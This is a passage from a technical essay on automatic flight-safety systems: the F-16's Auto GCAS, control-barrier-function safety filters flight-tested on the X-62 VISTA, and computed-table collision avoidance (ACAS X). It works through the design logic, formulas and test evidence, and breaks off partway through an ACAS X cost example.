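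Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, attributes 75% of F-16 deaths and 26% of aircraft losses to these accidents. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, gives the same figures ten years later, so they probably describe the fleet before it had the system. The 26% figure is also in doubt, because Wetsig, in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, puts the share of losses at roughly half.

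Engineers first tried warning the pilot. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems, but its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and many warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, had already identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the technology.

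An automatic system worked in tests by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes how Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003 and found that the study behind it gave accident counts without rates. After adding flying hours, he could show that most deaths in fighters occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

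### From terrain map to pull-up

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, the computer locates the aircraft on the map using GPS and inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's motion. According to *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a NASA briefing (Skoog, 2009), the computer then scans the map around the aircraft's likely path, sorts the height readings into bins by distance and keeps only the highest in each bin. This produces a two-dimensional profile of the landscape.

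The computer also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. In this prediction, after a short delay, the aircraft rolls to wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), then climbs in a straight line. The prediction uses a model of the aircraft that includes its mass, the weapons and fuel tanks it carries, and the available thrust.

The system acts when the predicted recovery path touches the terrain profile, including a safety buffer. A pilot can therefore dive straight at a mountain without triggering the system, as long as a recovery begun at that moment would still clear the mountain. As the limit approaches, chevrons converge on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up until the path ahead is clear, and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre at any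 time, or pull harder than 5 g.

A rough formula shows why the trigger cannot be a fixed altitude. Suppose an aircraft dives at speed v and angle γ, then pulls up at n times the force of gravity without changing speed. Before it is level, it loses a height of

(v²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a jet at 1,000 feet per second (about 590 knots) that is losing 900 feet of height per second, a 5 g pull-up takes about 4,100 feet. Every second spent rolling upright first costs another 900 feet. At half the speed and the same angle, the pull-up takes only about 1,000 feet.

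### A switch with a monitor

Hobbs and colleagues classify this design as a Simplex architecture. This architecture has a high-performance main controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup controller, a monitor that detects danger, and decision logic that switches between the two controllers. In the F-16, the main controller is the pilot and the backup is the roll and pull-up.

A state is recoverable if the backup manoeuvre, started there, misses the ground and ends in a climb that the aircraft can sustain. At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the pilot's command will lead to. If that state is recoverable, the pilot keeps control. If it is not, the backup starts at once, while the current state is still recoverable. An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the pilot does. The recoverable states form a safe set, and the backup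 manoeuvre makes that set invariant.

The computer only has to test the aircraft's current state, so nobody has to write down the set of safe states in advance, which would be infeasible for every combination of speed, attitude, load and terrain. However, safety then depends on the accuracy of the prediction, and Hobbs and colleagues note that checking a path at sampled instants does not strictly prove that it is safe between them.

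A plain switch can also pass control rapidly back and forth between the pilot and the backup at the edge of the safe set. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing the recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other filters gradually blend the pilot's command with the backup's.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

The developers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. According to Skoog, the ranking came from 22 years of research flying that involved more than 2,500 automatic recoveries and over 40 evaluation pilots.

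Preventing crashes, the system's purpose, comes last among its priorities because pilots can turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to do so. A system that could prevent 98% of crashes but was off for half of all flights would prevent 49% of them, far fewer than one that could prevent only 90% but was always left on. The developers' paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, also ranks avoiding nuisance above recovering the aircraft.

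The "do no harm" requirement is mostly about when Auto GCAS should not act. If the inertial sensors failed, for example, the computer might mistake down for up, roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it depends on and does not activate if it finds a fault, whereas MCAS acted on a single bad sensor. Auto GCAS also does not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or at an excessive angle of attack.

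Each of these exclusions gives up some protection. Another exclusion covers landings. Air Force Magazine describes an F-16 pilot who became disoriented on a landing approach in December 2014 and hit the ground. A pilot saved by the system wrote that it might have prevented that crash, but this probably depends on whether the aircraft was already in its landing configuration.

To keep the system from impeding the pilot, the developers defined a nuisance activation as one that comes before an alert pilot would have acted. They measured timing by how many seconds were left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at many speeds and angles and began an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, generally with at least 1.5 seconds left. An activation with less than 1.5 seconds left therefore does not count as a nuisance. Burns says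 the team set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left.

Because of this timing, the system also needs no sensor to detect whether the pilot is conscious. An alert pilot would already have pulled up, so a pilot who hasn't done so by then needs help, whatever the reason. Pilots could also see that the system was not competing with them. They knew the roll and pull-up from their training, and they could choose a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying. Even so, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, complain that academic researchers still pay too little attention to nuisance activations in such systems.

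### Ten seconds over Arizona

The student pilot who passed out over Arizona on 5 May 2016 was flying at more than 400 knots when his turn became a dive. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. It therefore descended at an average of at least 900 feet per second, or 533 knots, so it must have sped up considerably. The times in the table assume this average rate, but because the aircraft was accelerating, the later events were probably closer together than the table shows.

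| Altitude | Estimated time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 ft | 0 s | The aircraft is falling |
| 12,500 ft | 5.0 s | The instructor, in another jet, radios "two recover" |
| 11,000 ft | 6.7 s | A cockpit warning has just sounded; the instructor calls again |
| 9,000 ft | 8.9 s | The instructor calls a third time; Auto GCAS takes over |
| 8,000 ft | 10.0 s | The cockpit warning changes to "pull up" |

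The cockpit warning came about two seconds before Auto GCAS took over. A pilot who took four seconds to react, as Boeing assumed for the MAX, would have responded nearly two seconds after the takeover and about 1,600 feet lower. This student was unconscious and could not respond to the warning. He told Thuloweit, in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that he woke to the word "recover", was confused for about a second, then saw the ground and pulled, by which time the recovery had already begun.

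Shapiro reports that the aircraft descended to under 4,400 feet, presumably measured from sea level, so it lost at least 4,600 feet after the takeover. The formula above gives about 5,000 feet for a 5 g pull-up and one second of rolling, which is close for a crude estimate. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Some of that clearance came from the student. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* confirms that he added to the pull once he was awake. In the system's first save, in November 2014, the pilot pulled 7 g and levelled out about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic manoeuvre would have, according to Air Force Magazine. The size of that difference is uncertain because the magazine gives two heights for the recovery, 1,680 feet and just over 500 feet.

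### What the margins have to cover

The step-by-step safety argument holds only if the map, the position estimate and the predicted manoeuvre are accurate to within the buffers. Skoog lists the errors that the test team set out to measure, which were errors in the navigation system, in the terrain data and in how the autopilot flew the manoeuvre. Keeping the highest point in each bin guards against underestimating the height of the ground, and the buffer adds further height.

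The computer has to keep track of the aircraft's load because a heavily loaded jet may not be able to pull the full 5 g. In the example above, pulling 4 g instead would raise the height needed from 4,100 to about 5,350 feet. At that rate of descent, a margin of 0.25 to 0.8 seconds adds only 225 to 720 feet. A margin large enough to cover the difference of about 1,250 feet by itself would cause constant nuisance activations.

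Pilot behaviour is a smaller problem than it was on the MAX, but a disoriented pilot who is convinced that the aircraft is rolling the wrong way can still cancel the recovery.

Test crews approached these limits gradually. They simulated every run first, then flew it with at least four seconds to spare and worked down through three and two seconds to 1.5. The test plan included dives of up to 90 degrees, inverted flight and various loads. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about one in 550 fly-ups with 95% confidence, for conditions like those in the tests. The Air Force then ran further development and operational tests until the summer of 2014.

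### The 98% estimate

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, states that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from controlled flight into terrain in the F-16, but does not explain how the figure was derived. Doby, writing for the Air Force as it began fielding the system, predicted that it would eliminate 90% of such accidents. FlightGlobal, reporting on earlier American and Swedish tests, gave 95% for military aircraft in general.

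Hobbs and colleagues also mention 98%, but as the system's reliability, which test pilots found reassuring. Reliability normally means how often a system works when needed. The share of crashes it prevents also depends on whether the aircraft has the system, whether the pilot has left it on, and whether one of the exclusions applies. One figure may have turned into the other as people repeated it.

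Analysts usually estimate how many crashes a system would prevent by reviewing past accidents and judging which ones it would have stopped. The 34 accidents from 1992 to 2004 are too few to support a figure as precise as 98%, because a single miss would lower the result to 97%. The estimate is plausible for an aircraft with the system installed and switched on, but it is a forecast that service experience has not yet confirmed.

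### Counting the saves

The official totals differ mainly because they come from different dates. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports a count that a spokesperson for the manufacturer gave in 2021. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, an undated news report, gives a higher count from the head of the company's Israeli branch.

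| Date of count | Pilots | Aircraft | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | 2 | 2 | Air Force Magazine |
| August 2016 | 4 | 4 | Thuloweit; Shapiro |
| 2021 | 11 | 10 | Popular Science |
| Undated, probably after 2021 | 12 | 11 | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Undated, online in August 2026 | 13 | 12 | Lockheed Martin |
| Undated, probably after 2021 | at least 13 | 12 | JNS |

There is one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the jets was a two-seater.

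Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without Auto GCAS. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science about two pilots who blacked out over Nevada in 2020. Both woke during the automatic pull-up and helped with it, but the centre concluded that they would have reacted too late on their own. Such a judgement is necessary because most blackouts do not end in a crash. The centre recorded eight blackouts across several aircraft types that fiscal year, and Auto GCAS activated in only two of them.

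The 12 saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies and that people are alive because of it, but only weak evidence of how often it works. Even if those were the only emergencies in which it was needed, 12 successes in a row would show with 95% confidence only that it works at least 78% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it works at least 98% of the time would take 149 successes in a row.

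A save does not necessarily prevent a death, because some pilots eject or otherwise survive. At the 1992–2004 rate of 24 deaths in 34 accidents, 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine people. The true number is probably higher, since an unconscious pilot cannot eject.

Mapes's complaint about missing denominators applies here too. The best evidence would compare the rate of ground collisions per flight hour before and after aircraft were fitted with the system. Wetsig quotes a laboratory expert who says the system has "essentially solved" the problem in the newer F-16s, but gives no rate. The sample is so small that any failure would matter a great deal. Popular Science mentions a pilot from the Thunderbirds, the Air Force display team, who died after a blackout in 2018, but does not say whether the jet had Auto GCAS.

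### Nuisance activations and crashes it cannot prevent

The official accounts list the saves but not unneeded fly-ups. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the FAA by a team with experience testing the military system, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) accept that "some nuisance is expected" in combat aircraft. Engineers adjusted the predictions and buffers after 2010 to reduce the nuisance, and Thuloweit mentions later fixes for problems that appeared in service.

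Many crashes are outside the system's scope. Collisions with other aircraft, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses, need a different system. A pull-up also cannot save a jet that has no thrust to climb away. Republic World's *US F-16 Fighting Falcon Crashes In Michigan* reported that a Texas Air National Guard F-16 crashed in September 2026 after a suspected bird strike knocked out its engine. The pilot ejected safely. Older F-16s went without the system for years because their analogue flight computers could not run the software. The Air Force planned to begin fitting it to more than 300 of them in 2022.

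The manoeuvre does not suit every aircraft. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, explains that transports and bombers climb too poorly to rely on a single pull-up and may need to turn around the terrain instead. Light civil aircraft are similarly limited because their autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. LeClair and colleagues flew an experimental version of the system on a light aircraft for 61 hours. They found few nuisance activations when the system could choose among several escape paths, but they also found critical deficiencies in the software.

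Civil approval would require a different kind of evidence from the Air Force's flight tests. LeClair and colleagues propose that regulators accept a small risk that the system causes a crash if it prevents many more, as they already do for systems that keep airliners apart. They suggest that a single failure of Auto GCAS could rate as low as "major", the rating that Boeing gave MCAS, but acknowledge that such a failure could easily become catastrophic unless alerts and procedures lead the pilot to step in promptly. A manufacturer using that rating would therefore have to show that ordinary private pilots step in promptly when they are close to the ground and have little time to react.

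## A safety filter flown on an F-16 test aircraft

Guardrails, a safety filter, flew on a modified F-16 in September 2024. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the filter mixes more and more of a safe manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, so the pilot can keep flying right along the limit. Auto GCAS, by contrast, leaves an F-16 pilot in full control until the last second and then takes over completely. Andrew Singletary, Max Cohen, Tamas Molnar and Aaron Ames reported the Guardrails flights in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, published in March 2026. To their knowledge, these were the first flights of a controller based on control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

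### A barrier function that would stop an aircraft in mid-air

Several of the tests used a geofence, a virtual boundary that the aircraft must not cross. The distance h from the aircraft to the boundary cannot be used directly as the barrier function, because dh/dt depends only on the aircraft's current velocity, which no control can change instantly. The basic barrier condition therefore contains no command for a filter to adjust.

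Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*. They first added the closing speed to the function, making it h + (1/γ)·dh/dt for a positive constant γ. Acceleration and pitching affect this function immediately, but rolling, which an aeroplane must do before it can turn, does not. The filter therefore never turned the aircraft. In front of a vertical fence, it slowed the simulated aircraft to a stop in mid-air. This met the safety requirement, which concerned only position, and the model had no minimum flying speed to rule it out.

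To fix this, the team calculated the turn rate that safety requires at each moment and subtracted a penalty from the barrier function when the actual turn rate differed from it. This technique, called backstepping, let the filter use roll as well. In simulation, the aircraft avoided another aircraft and then turned to fly parallel to a fence. The team also tested the collision-avoidance part on a detailed model of the F-16 that later carried Guardrails, with a neural network as the pilot, and the filter again prevented a collision.

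The safety proof for this filter assumed the filter could command any roll rate or acceleration. Molnar and colleagues tuned the filter until its commands stayed within reasonable bounds in their simulations, but this doesn't guarantee that they will stay within those bounds in other encounters. They named the backup set method, which Guardrails uses, as the way to provably respect control limits.

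### Simulating the escape in advance

The engineers first choose a backup manoeuvre and a backup safe set. The set is a small group of states that break no limit, and the manoeuvre can keep the aircraft within it indefinitely. For Guardrails, the manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter, and the backup safe set contains the states in which that turn is complete. Turning takes the aircraft away from a fence, and staying level keeps it above a floor and below a ceiling.

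Restricting the aircraft to the backup safe set would make it useless, since it could only ever fly away from the fence. But an aircraft outside this set is also safe if it can still get there without breaking a limit. To find out, the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state for a fixed time T and calculates

h_I = the smaller of (the lowest h along the predicted path) and (h_b at its end),

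where h measures the margin to the limits and h_b is zero or positive inside the backup safe set. The states with h_I ≥ 0 form the implicit safe set. It is "implicit" because, as in Auto GCAS, the computer only tests the current state and never works out the whole set. If there are several limits, h is the smallest of their margins.

The filter then blends the two commands:

k = (1 − λ)·k_pilot + λ·k_backup, with λ = exp(−β·max(0, h_I)).

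The positive constant β sets how close to the limit the aircraft gets before the filter has a noticeable effect. In an invented example, the margin is measured in seconds and β is 0.5 per second. The pilot commands a roll of 60 degrees per second towards a fence, and the backup manoeuvre requires a roll of 30 degrees per second away from it.

| Margin h_I | Filter's share λ | Resulting roll command |
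|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 0.05 | 56°/s towards the fence |
| 2 s | 0.37 | 27°/s towards the fence |
| 0.8 s | 0.67 | about zero |
| 0.5 s | 0.78 | 10°/s away from the fence |
| 0 s | 1 | 30°/s away from the fence |

At a margin of 0.8 seconds, the aircraft stops rolling, although the pilot is still pushing and has a third of the control. λ never reaches zero, so the filter always changes the pilot's command at least slightly. At a margin of 12 seconds, the filter's share of the control would be 0.25%.

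The backup manoeuvre should also lead away from the limit. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, explain that if a drone's backup manoeuvre only stopped it at a virtual wall, λ would be close to 1 there and the pilot would have almost no control to fly it away. They therefore designed a manoeuvre that backs the drone away from the wall before stopping it.

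### Why the blend is safe

As with Auto GCAS, the backup manoeuvre alone keeps the aircraft in the implicit safe set. One second into the manoeuvre, the aircraft is one second further along the predicted path, and the new prediction extends one second further into the backup safe set. The manoeuvre never leaves that set, so the new prediction also passes the test.

With the pilot's commands included, the aircraft still cannot leave the set without first reaching the boundary, where h_I = 0, because its state changes continuously. At the boundary λ equals 1, so the pilot's commands have no effect and the aircraft moves exactly as it would under the backup manoeuvre, which does not cross the boundary. By Nagumo's condition, this is enough to make the set invariant. Any continuous λ that equals 1 at zero margin would work, not just the exponential formula.

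Unlike the earlier filter, this one guarantees that its commands stay within the control limits. If the pilot's command and the backup manoeuvre's command are both roll rates between −90 and 90 degrees per second, any mixture of the two is also in that range. As van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, this holds whenever the set of permitted commands is convex, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its members.

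Blending also requires less computation. A filter that chooses the safe command closest to the pilot's must calculate how the predicted path would shift if the current state were slightly different. For an aircraft model with eight state variables, van Wijk and colleagues count 72 differential equations to solve at each step, while the blended filter needs only the eight that predict the path. They add that certification rules may exclude methods that solve a large optimisation problem in flight, which would be another reason to prefer a simple formula.

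The theorem assumes that the aircraft starts inside the implicit safe set, that the computer has the correct state of the aircraft, that the model predicts its motion correctly, and that the backup manoeuvre keeps it in the backup safe set. The last assumption can fail inside a closed boundary, because an aircraft that turns away from one side and flies straight will eventually reach the opposite side, whereas it could fly away from a single straight fence for ever. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* does not prove that its backup set is invariant, and it gives an example of a suitable turn controller rather than the one that flew. Van Wijk and colleagues used a steady level circle, which is easier to defend. They prove that the aircraft never crosses the fence if the centre of the circle is more than one turning radius away from it.

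### A turn in the wind

Guardrails predicts the aircraft's path with a model that treats the aircraft as a point that always travels in the direction of its nose. In the model, roll rate and load factor (lift divided by weight, which the pilot feels as g) follow their commands with a simple lag. The model leaves out wind.

In a level turn at bank angle φ, the vertical part of the lift has to balance the weight, and the horizontal part pulls the aircraft round. If L is the lift, m the mass, V the speed and R the radius, then

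L·cos φ = mg and L·sin φ = mV²/R.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives R = V²/(g·tan φ). The load factor is 1/cos φ. At 200 m/s, and with a wind of 20 m/s blowing towards the fence, this gives:

| Bank angle | Load factor | Radius | Time to turn 90° | Drift in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.4 g | 4.08 km | 32.0 s | 640 m |
| 60° | 2.0 g | 2.35 km | 18.5 s | 370 m |
| 75° | 3.9 g | 1.09 km | 8.6 s | 172 m |

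In a simplified example that ignores the time taken to roll, the aircraft flies straight at the fence and begins a 60-degree banked turn at the last moment the model allows, 2.35 km away. In still air, it would just touch the fence as it became parallel to it. But the wind blows towards the fence and carries the aircraft 370 m past it during the 18.5 seconds of this quarter turn. The aircraft drifts another 12 m or so before the turn brings it back. A steeper turn reduces the drift in metres, but at this wind and speed the drift is always about 16% of the turn's radius.

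In practice, the blend would help because it starts well before the last moment, leaving some room that is not included in the theorem. The computer also repeats its prediction from the measured position, so λ rises sooner if the wind has already pushed the aircraft closer to the fence than expected. Once λ reaches 1, however, the filter can only fly its planned turn, even if a tighter one would still keep the aircraft inside the fence.

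### Fourteen test points

Blended filters had already flown on drones. Singletary and colleagues ran one on a 10-gram microcontroller that took about 0.35 milliseconds per calculation. Their racing drone reached 104 km/h, began to brake 15 m from a virtual wall and stopped 1.7 m short of it, even though the pilot was trying to fly through it. In another test, the pilot sent no commands at a height of 70 m to simulate a radio failure, and the filter stopped the drone's fall 1.8 m above the ground.

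The Guardrails tests used the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that serves as a testbed for autonomous flight. The team worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base and completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. An AI system can fly the VISTA, but a human pilot flew these tests, often with instructions to break the limits.

The simplest test limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, commanding far more than 4 g. The filter replaced any command outside the range with the nearest limit. In the model, the load factor moves steadily towards its commanded value and never passes it, so limiting the command also limits the load factor, and the filter did not need a backup manoeuvre. On the real aircraft, the measured load factor exceeded the limits by fractions of a g.

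The next test had a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. Starting just below 21,000 feet, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed between the two throughout. λ remained below 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ fell quickly whenever the pilot steered away from a limit.

In the geofence test, the aircraft flew straight at the boundary. After about 25 seconds the filter's commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the fence. For the next 25 seconds or so the pilot tried to roll towards the fence, but with λ close to 1 the aircraft hardly responded.

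The remaining tests combined limits. In one, the pilot approached the fence with the nose about five degrees down, so that the aircraft would reach it and the altitude floor at about the same time. The filter banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees while commanding between 1 and 3 g to keep it above the floor, and the pilot ended the test by taking over. Another test added a load-factor limit, and the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. The pilot flew away, turned back hard and flew at the fence again with the nose down. When the pilot then pulled up at the floor, the filter allowed the climb but limited the command to 4 g. In a final test, the pilot repeated such attempts for ten minutes.

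These combinations are demanding because the aircraft must use the same lift to stay within several limits. At 75 degrees of bank and 4 g, the vertical part of the lift is only 1.04 times the weight, so very little is left to pull the aircraft up from a floor. Separate filters for the fence and the floor could easily issue conflicting commands. Guardrails avoids this by checking a single manoeuvre, whose commands are already limited to the permitted load factors, against the fence and the altitude limits together.

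### The 100% success rate

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports a 100% success rate on the 14 test points but also discusses "minor safety violations". These statements are consistent only if slightly exceeding the load-factor limit does not count as a failure. The aircraft slightly exceeded that limit in the load-factor test and in both tests that combined all three limits. It stayed within the altitude and geofence limits in every test the team describes.

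Going slightly over 4 g did no harm here, since F-16 pilots routinely pull much more, but it would matter if the limit were the load at which something breaks. The team attributes the overshoot to a mismatch between the simple lag in the model and the more complicated response of the real aircraft. As with the braking vehicle on a wet floor, the error was in an assumption rather than in the mathematics. The team suggests either cutting off commands a little below the true limit or treating the load factor as part of the aircraft's state and using a better model of how it responds.

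Fourteen successes in a row, if treated as independent trials, show with 95% confidence only that the filter succeeds at least 81% of the time in similar tests. Auto GCAS made more than 100 times as many automatic recoveries in its flight tests. The evidence for Guardrails is somewhat stronger than 14 trials would provide, because a single test point could contain several attempts to break a limit, but attempts by the same pilot on the same day are not independent. The paper gives no wind speeds for the test days, so the results do not show how the filter performs in wind. Singletary co-founded and runs 3Laws, which develops safety products from this research, so tests by an outside group would be valuable.

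The flights are good evidence that the method is practical. The filter ran in real time on a fast jet, and its simple model was accurate enough to keep the aircraft within its position limits while the pilot tried to break them. This was a harder test than ordinary flying because the pilot could choose the most difficult moment to push against the limits.

The team justifies the simple model by citing theorems that extend safety guarantees from simplified models to real machines, and the success of such models on drones and legged robots. The theorems hold only under certain conditions. For example, one that Molnar and colleagues prove requires the aircraft's existing flight controller to correct its tracking errors at an exponential rate, and faster than the safety condition lets the margin shrink. The Guardrails team does not show that the VISTA meets conditions of this kind, so it is reasonable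 to expect the guarantee to hold for the full aircraft, but this has not been shown.

### Oscillation, caution and lost speed

While the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. As it neared the floor, λ rose and the backup manoeuvre pushed the aircraft away, which lowered λ and gave the pilot enough control to push down again. A steeper blending function or a stronger backup manoeuvre would reduce the bouncing, but the team decided against both because it prioritised leaving the pilot some control near the limit.

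Earlier research disagreed about which type of filter is prone to this. Singletary and colleagues compared the two on a simulated inverted pendulum and found that the optimising filter oscillated near the limit when tuned aggressively, while the blended one did not. Van Wijk and colleagues found the opposite with an aircraft model like the one in Guardrails, flying at 200 m/s. Their blended filter kept the aircraft inside the fence but rocked it from side to side, while the aircraft flew smoothly with the optimising filter. Tuning probably explains much of the difference, but the bouncing on the VISTA shows that blended filters can have this problem.

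Van Wijk and colleagues propose a compromise. The computer still mixes the pilot's command with the backup, but it calculates the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier conditions along the predicted path. A short formula gives this λ, and the method needs 24 differential equations instead of 72. In simulation, it removed the rocking. The drawback is that the filter must apply the same λ to roll and pitch, even when only one needs correcting.

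The Guardrails team also found the filter too cautious in some situations. For example, it began to act while the aircraft was still relatively far from the altitude floor, which took control from the pilot unnecessarily. Better backup manoeuvres might help, such as a turn whose bank angle depends on the distance to the fence.

A more serious limitation is that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails does not control airspeed, and none of the tests included a limit on the angle of attack. Steep turns slow an aircraft and raise its stalling speed, which is proportional to the square root of the load factor. In a level turn at 75 degrees of bank, the stalling speed is almost twice its value in straight flight. A filter that enforces only position and load-factor limits could therefore, in principle, bring the aircraft close to a stall without violating any of those limits.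 The team lists limits on angle of attack and pitch among its next steps, along with a manoeuvre for avoiding other aircraft.

### Making room for disturbances

Other work on backup manoeuvres accounts for the missing wind. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the designer knows the largest disturbance that can occur. The real path can drift from the predicted one, and the possible drift grows with the length of the prediction. At each point of the predicted path, the filter therefore requires a margin at least as large as the possible drift by that time. In the turning example, with wind of up to 20 m/s, the required margin would grow from zero at the start of the turn to 370 m after 18.5 seconds.

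That calculation is easy because a steady wind simply carries the aircraft along. For machines in general, the paper uses the bound

drift after τ seconds ≤ (ξ/L)·(e^(Lτ) − 1),

where ξ is the largest disturbance and L limits how quickly two nearby paths can separate. The exponential makes this very cautious over long predictions. With ξ = 20 m/s, τ = 18.5 s and an illustrative L of 0.1 per second, the bound is about 1,070 m, nearly three times the actual drift. Tighter bounds are available for some systems, such as those in which the backup manoeuvre draws neighbouring paths together.

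Planning for the worst wind at all times wastes space on calm days. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, therefore estimate the disturbance during operation by comparing how the machine moves with how the model says it should move. The prediction includes the estimated disturbance, and the extra margin only has to cover the error in the estimate. If the disturbance never exceeds D and never changes faster than r per second, an estimator with gain a has an error after t seconds of at most

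D·e^(−at) + (r/a)·(1 − e^(−at)).

If the wind is at most 20 m/s and changes by at most 0.1 m/s each second, a gain of 0.5 per second reduces the possible error from 20 m/s to about 0.3 m/s in ten seconds. The extra margin needed after 18.5 seconds is then about 23 m, which allows for further changes in the wind during the turn. On a calm day this saves nearly 350 m of airspace. If a 20 m/s wind is blowing towards the fence, the aircraft still has to turn 370 m earlier, but the prediction now includes that distance.

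In simulations, the main controller drove a simple vehicle towards a boundary. A backup filter that ignored the disturbance let the vehicle cross. The filter with the estimator kept the vehicle safe and allowed higher speeds than the worst-case version from 2024. It also protected a simulated quadrotor that had lost its radio link. The method needs more computing, since a model with eight state variables requires 136 differential equations. The estimator in these examples also assumes perfect knowledge of the machine's position and speed. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the approach to uncertainty about the machine itself, and proves for one flying vehicle that the backup set is invariant for every value of the uncertain parameters in a declared range.

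These methods replace the unrealistic assumption of no wind with a bound on the wind that a designer can check against weather records. The estimator helps less when the bound on the wind's rate of change is higher, and real gusts can be abrupt. If the wind in the example could change by 1 m/s each second instead of 0.1 m/s, the extra margin would rise from 23 m to about 210 m, more than half the margin the worst-case filter needs.

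## Collision avoidance between aircraft: verifying computed tables and neural networks

Unlike a geofence, another aircraft moves, and its pilot may climb, turn or continue straight. Since the early 1990s, airliners have used the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) to avoid other aircraft. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by querying their transponders, the radios that report an aircraft's altitude, and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. Its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), gives the same kind of advice but bases it on a table that a computer calculated in advance. Researchers have tried to prove that the advice is safe, both for these tables and for neural networks that imitate a version for drones.

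### From rules to a computed table

In 1986 an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The FAA then required TCAS on large airliners. The current version, TCAS II, gives two kinds of warning, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A traffic advisory, spoken as "Traffic, traffic", alerts the crew to another aircraft nearby. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or adjust their vertical speed. Pilots train to obey a resolution advisory immediately, but not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone (Wagner, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, 2026).

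Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand from the geometry of flight paths. The rules often produce unnecessary advisories, for example when one aircraft climbs quickly towards another but is about to level off 1,000 feet below it.

ACAS X starts from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices with uncertain results. At each step, the controller chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. In ACAS X, the state includes the aircraft's relative height and vertical speeds, and the action is to issue a particular advisory or none at all. The probabilities describe how the other aircraft, called the intruder, might manoeuvre and how the pilot might respond. They form part of an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they meet.

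Sensor error adds another uncertainty. A tracking module estimates which states fit the readings and how probable each one is, and a second module weights the table's scores by those probabilities before it picks an advisory. EUROCAE (2023), the European standards body for aviation equipment, has published descriptions of both modules that manufacturers can implement in their own software.

The designers assign a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to an advisory. A near-collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the last moment to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every state.

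### How costs set the moment of an alert

In an invented example, two aircraft are on course to meet. In every ten seconds, there is a 40% chance that one of them changes course and the conflict disappears. A near-collision costs 1,000 points and an alert costs 10. If q is the chance of a near-collision despite an alert now, the lowest expected cost V with t seconds left is

V(t) = the smaller of (10 + 1,000·q) and 0.6·V(t − 10), with V(0) = 1,000.

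| Time left | Chance of near-collision after an alert now | Cost of alerting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 30% | 310 | 600 | Alert |
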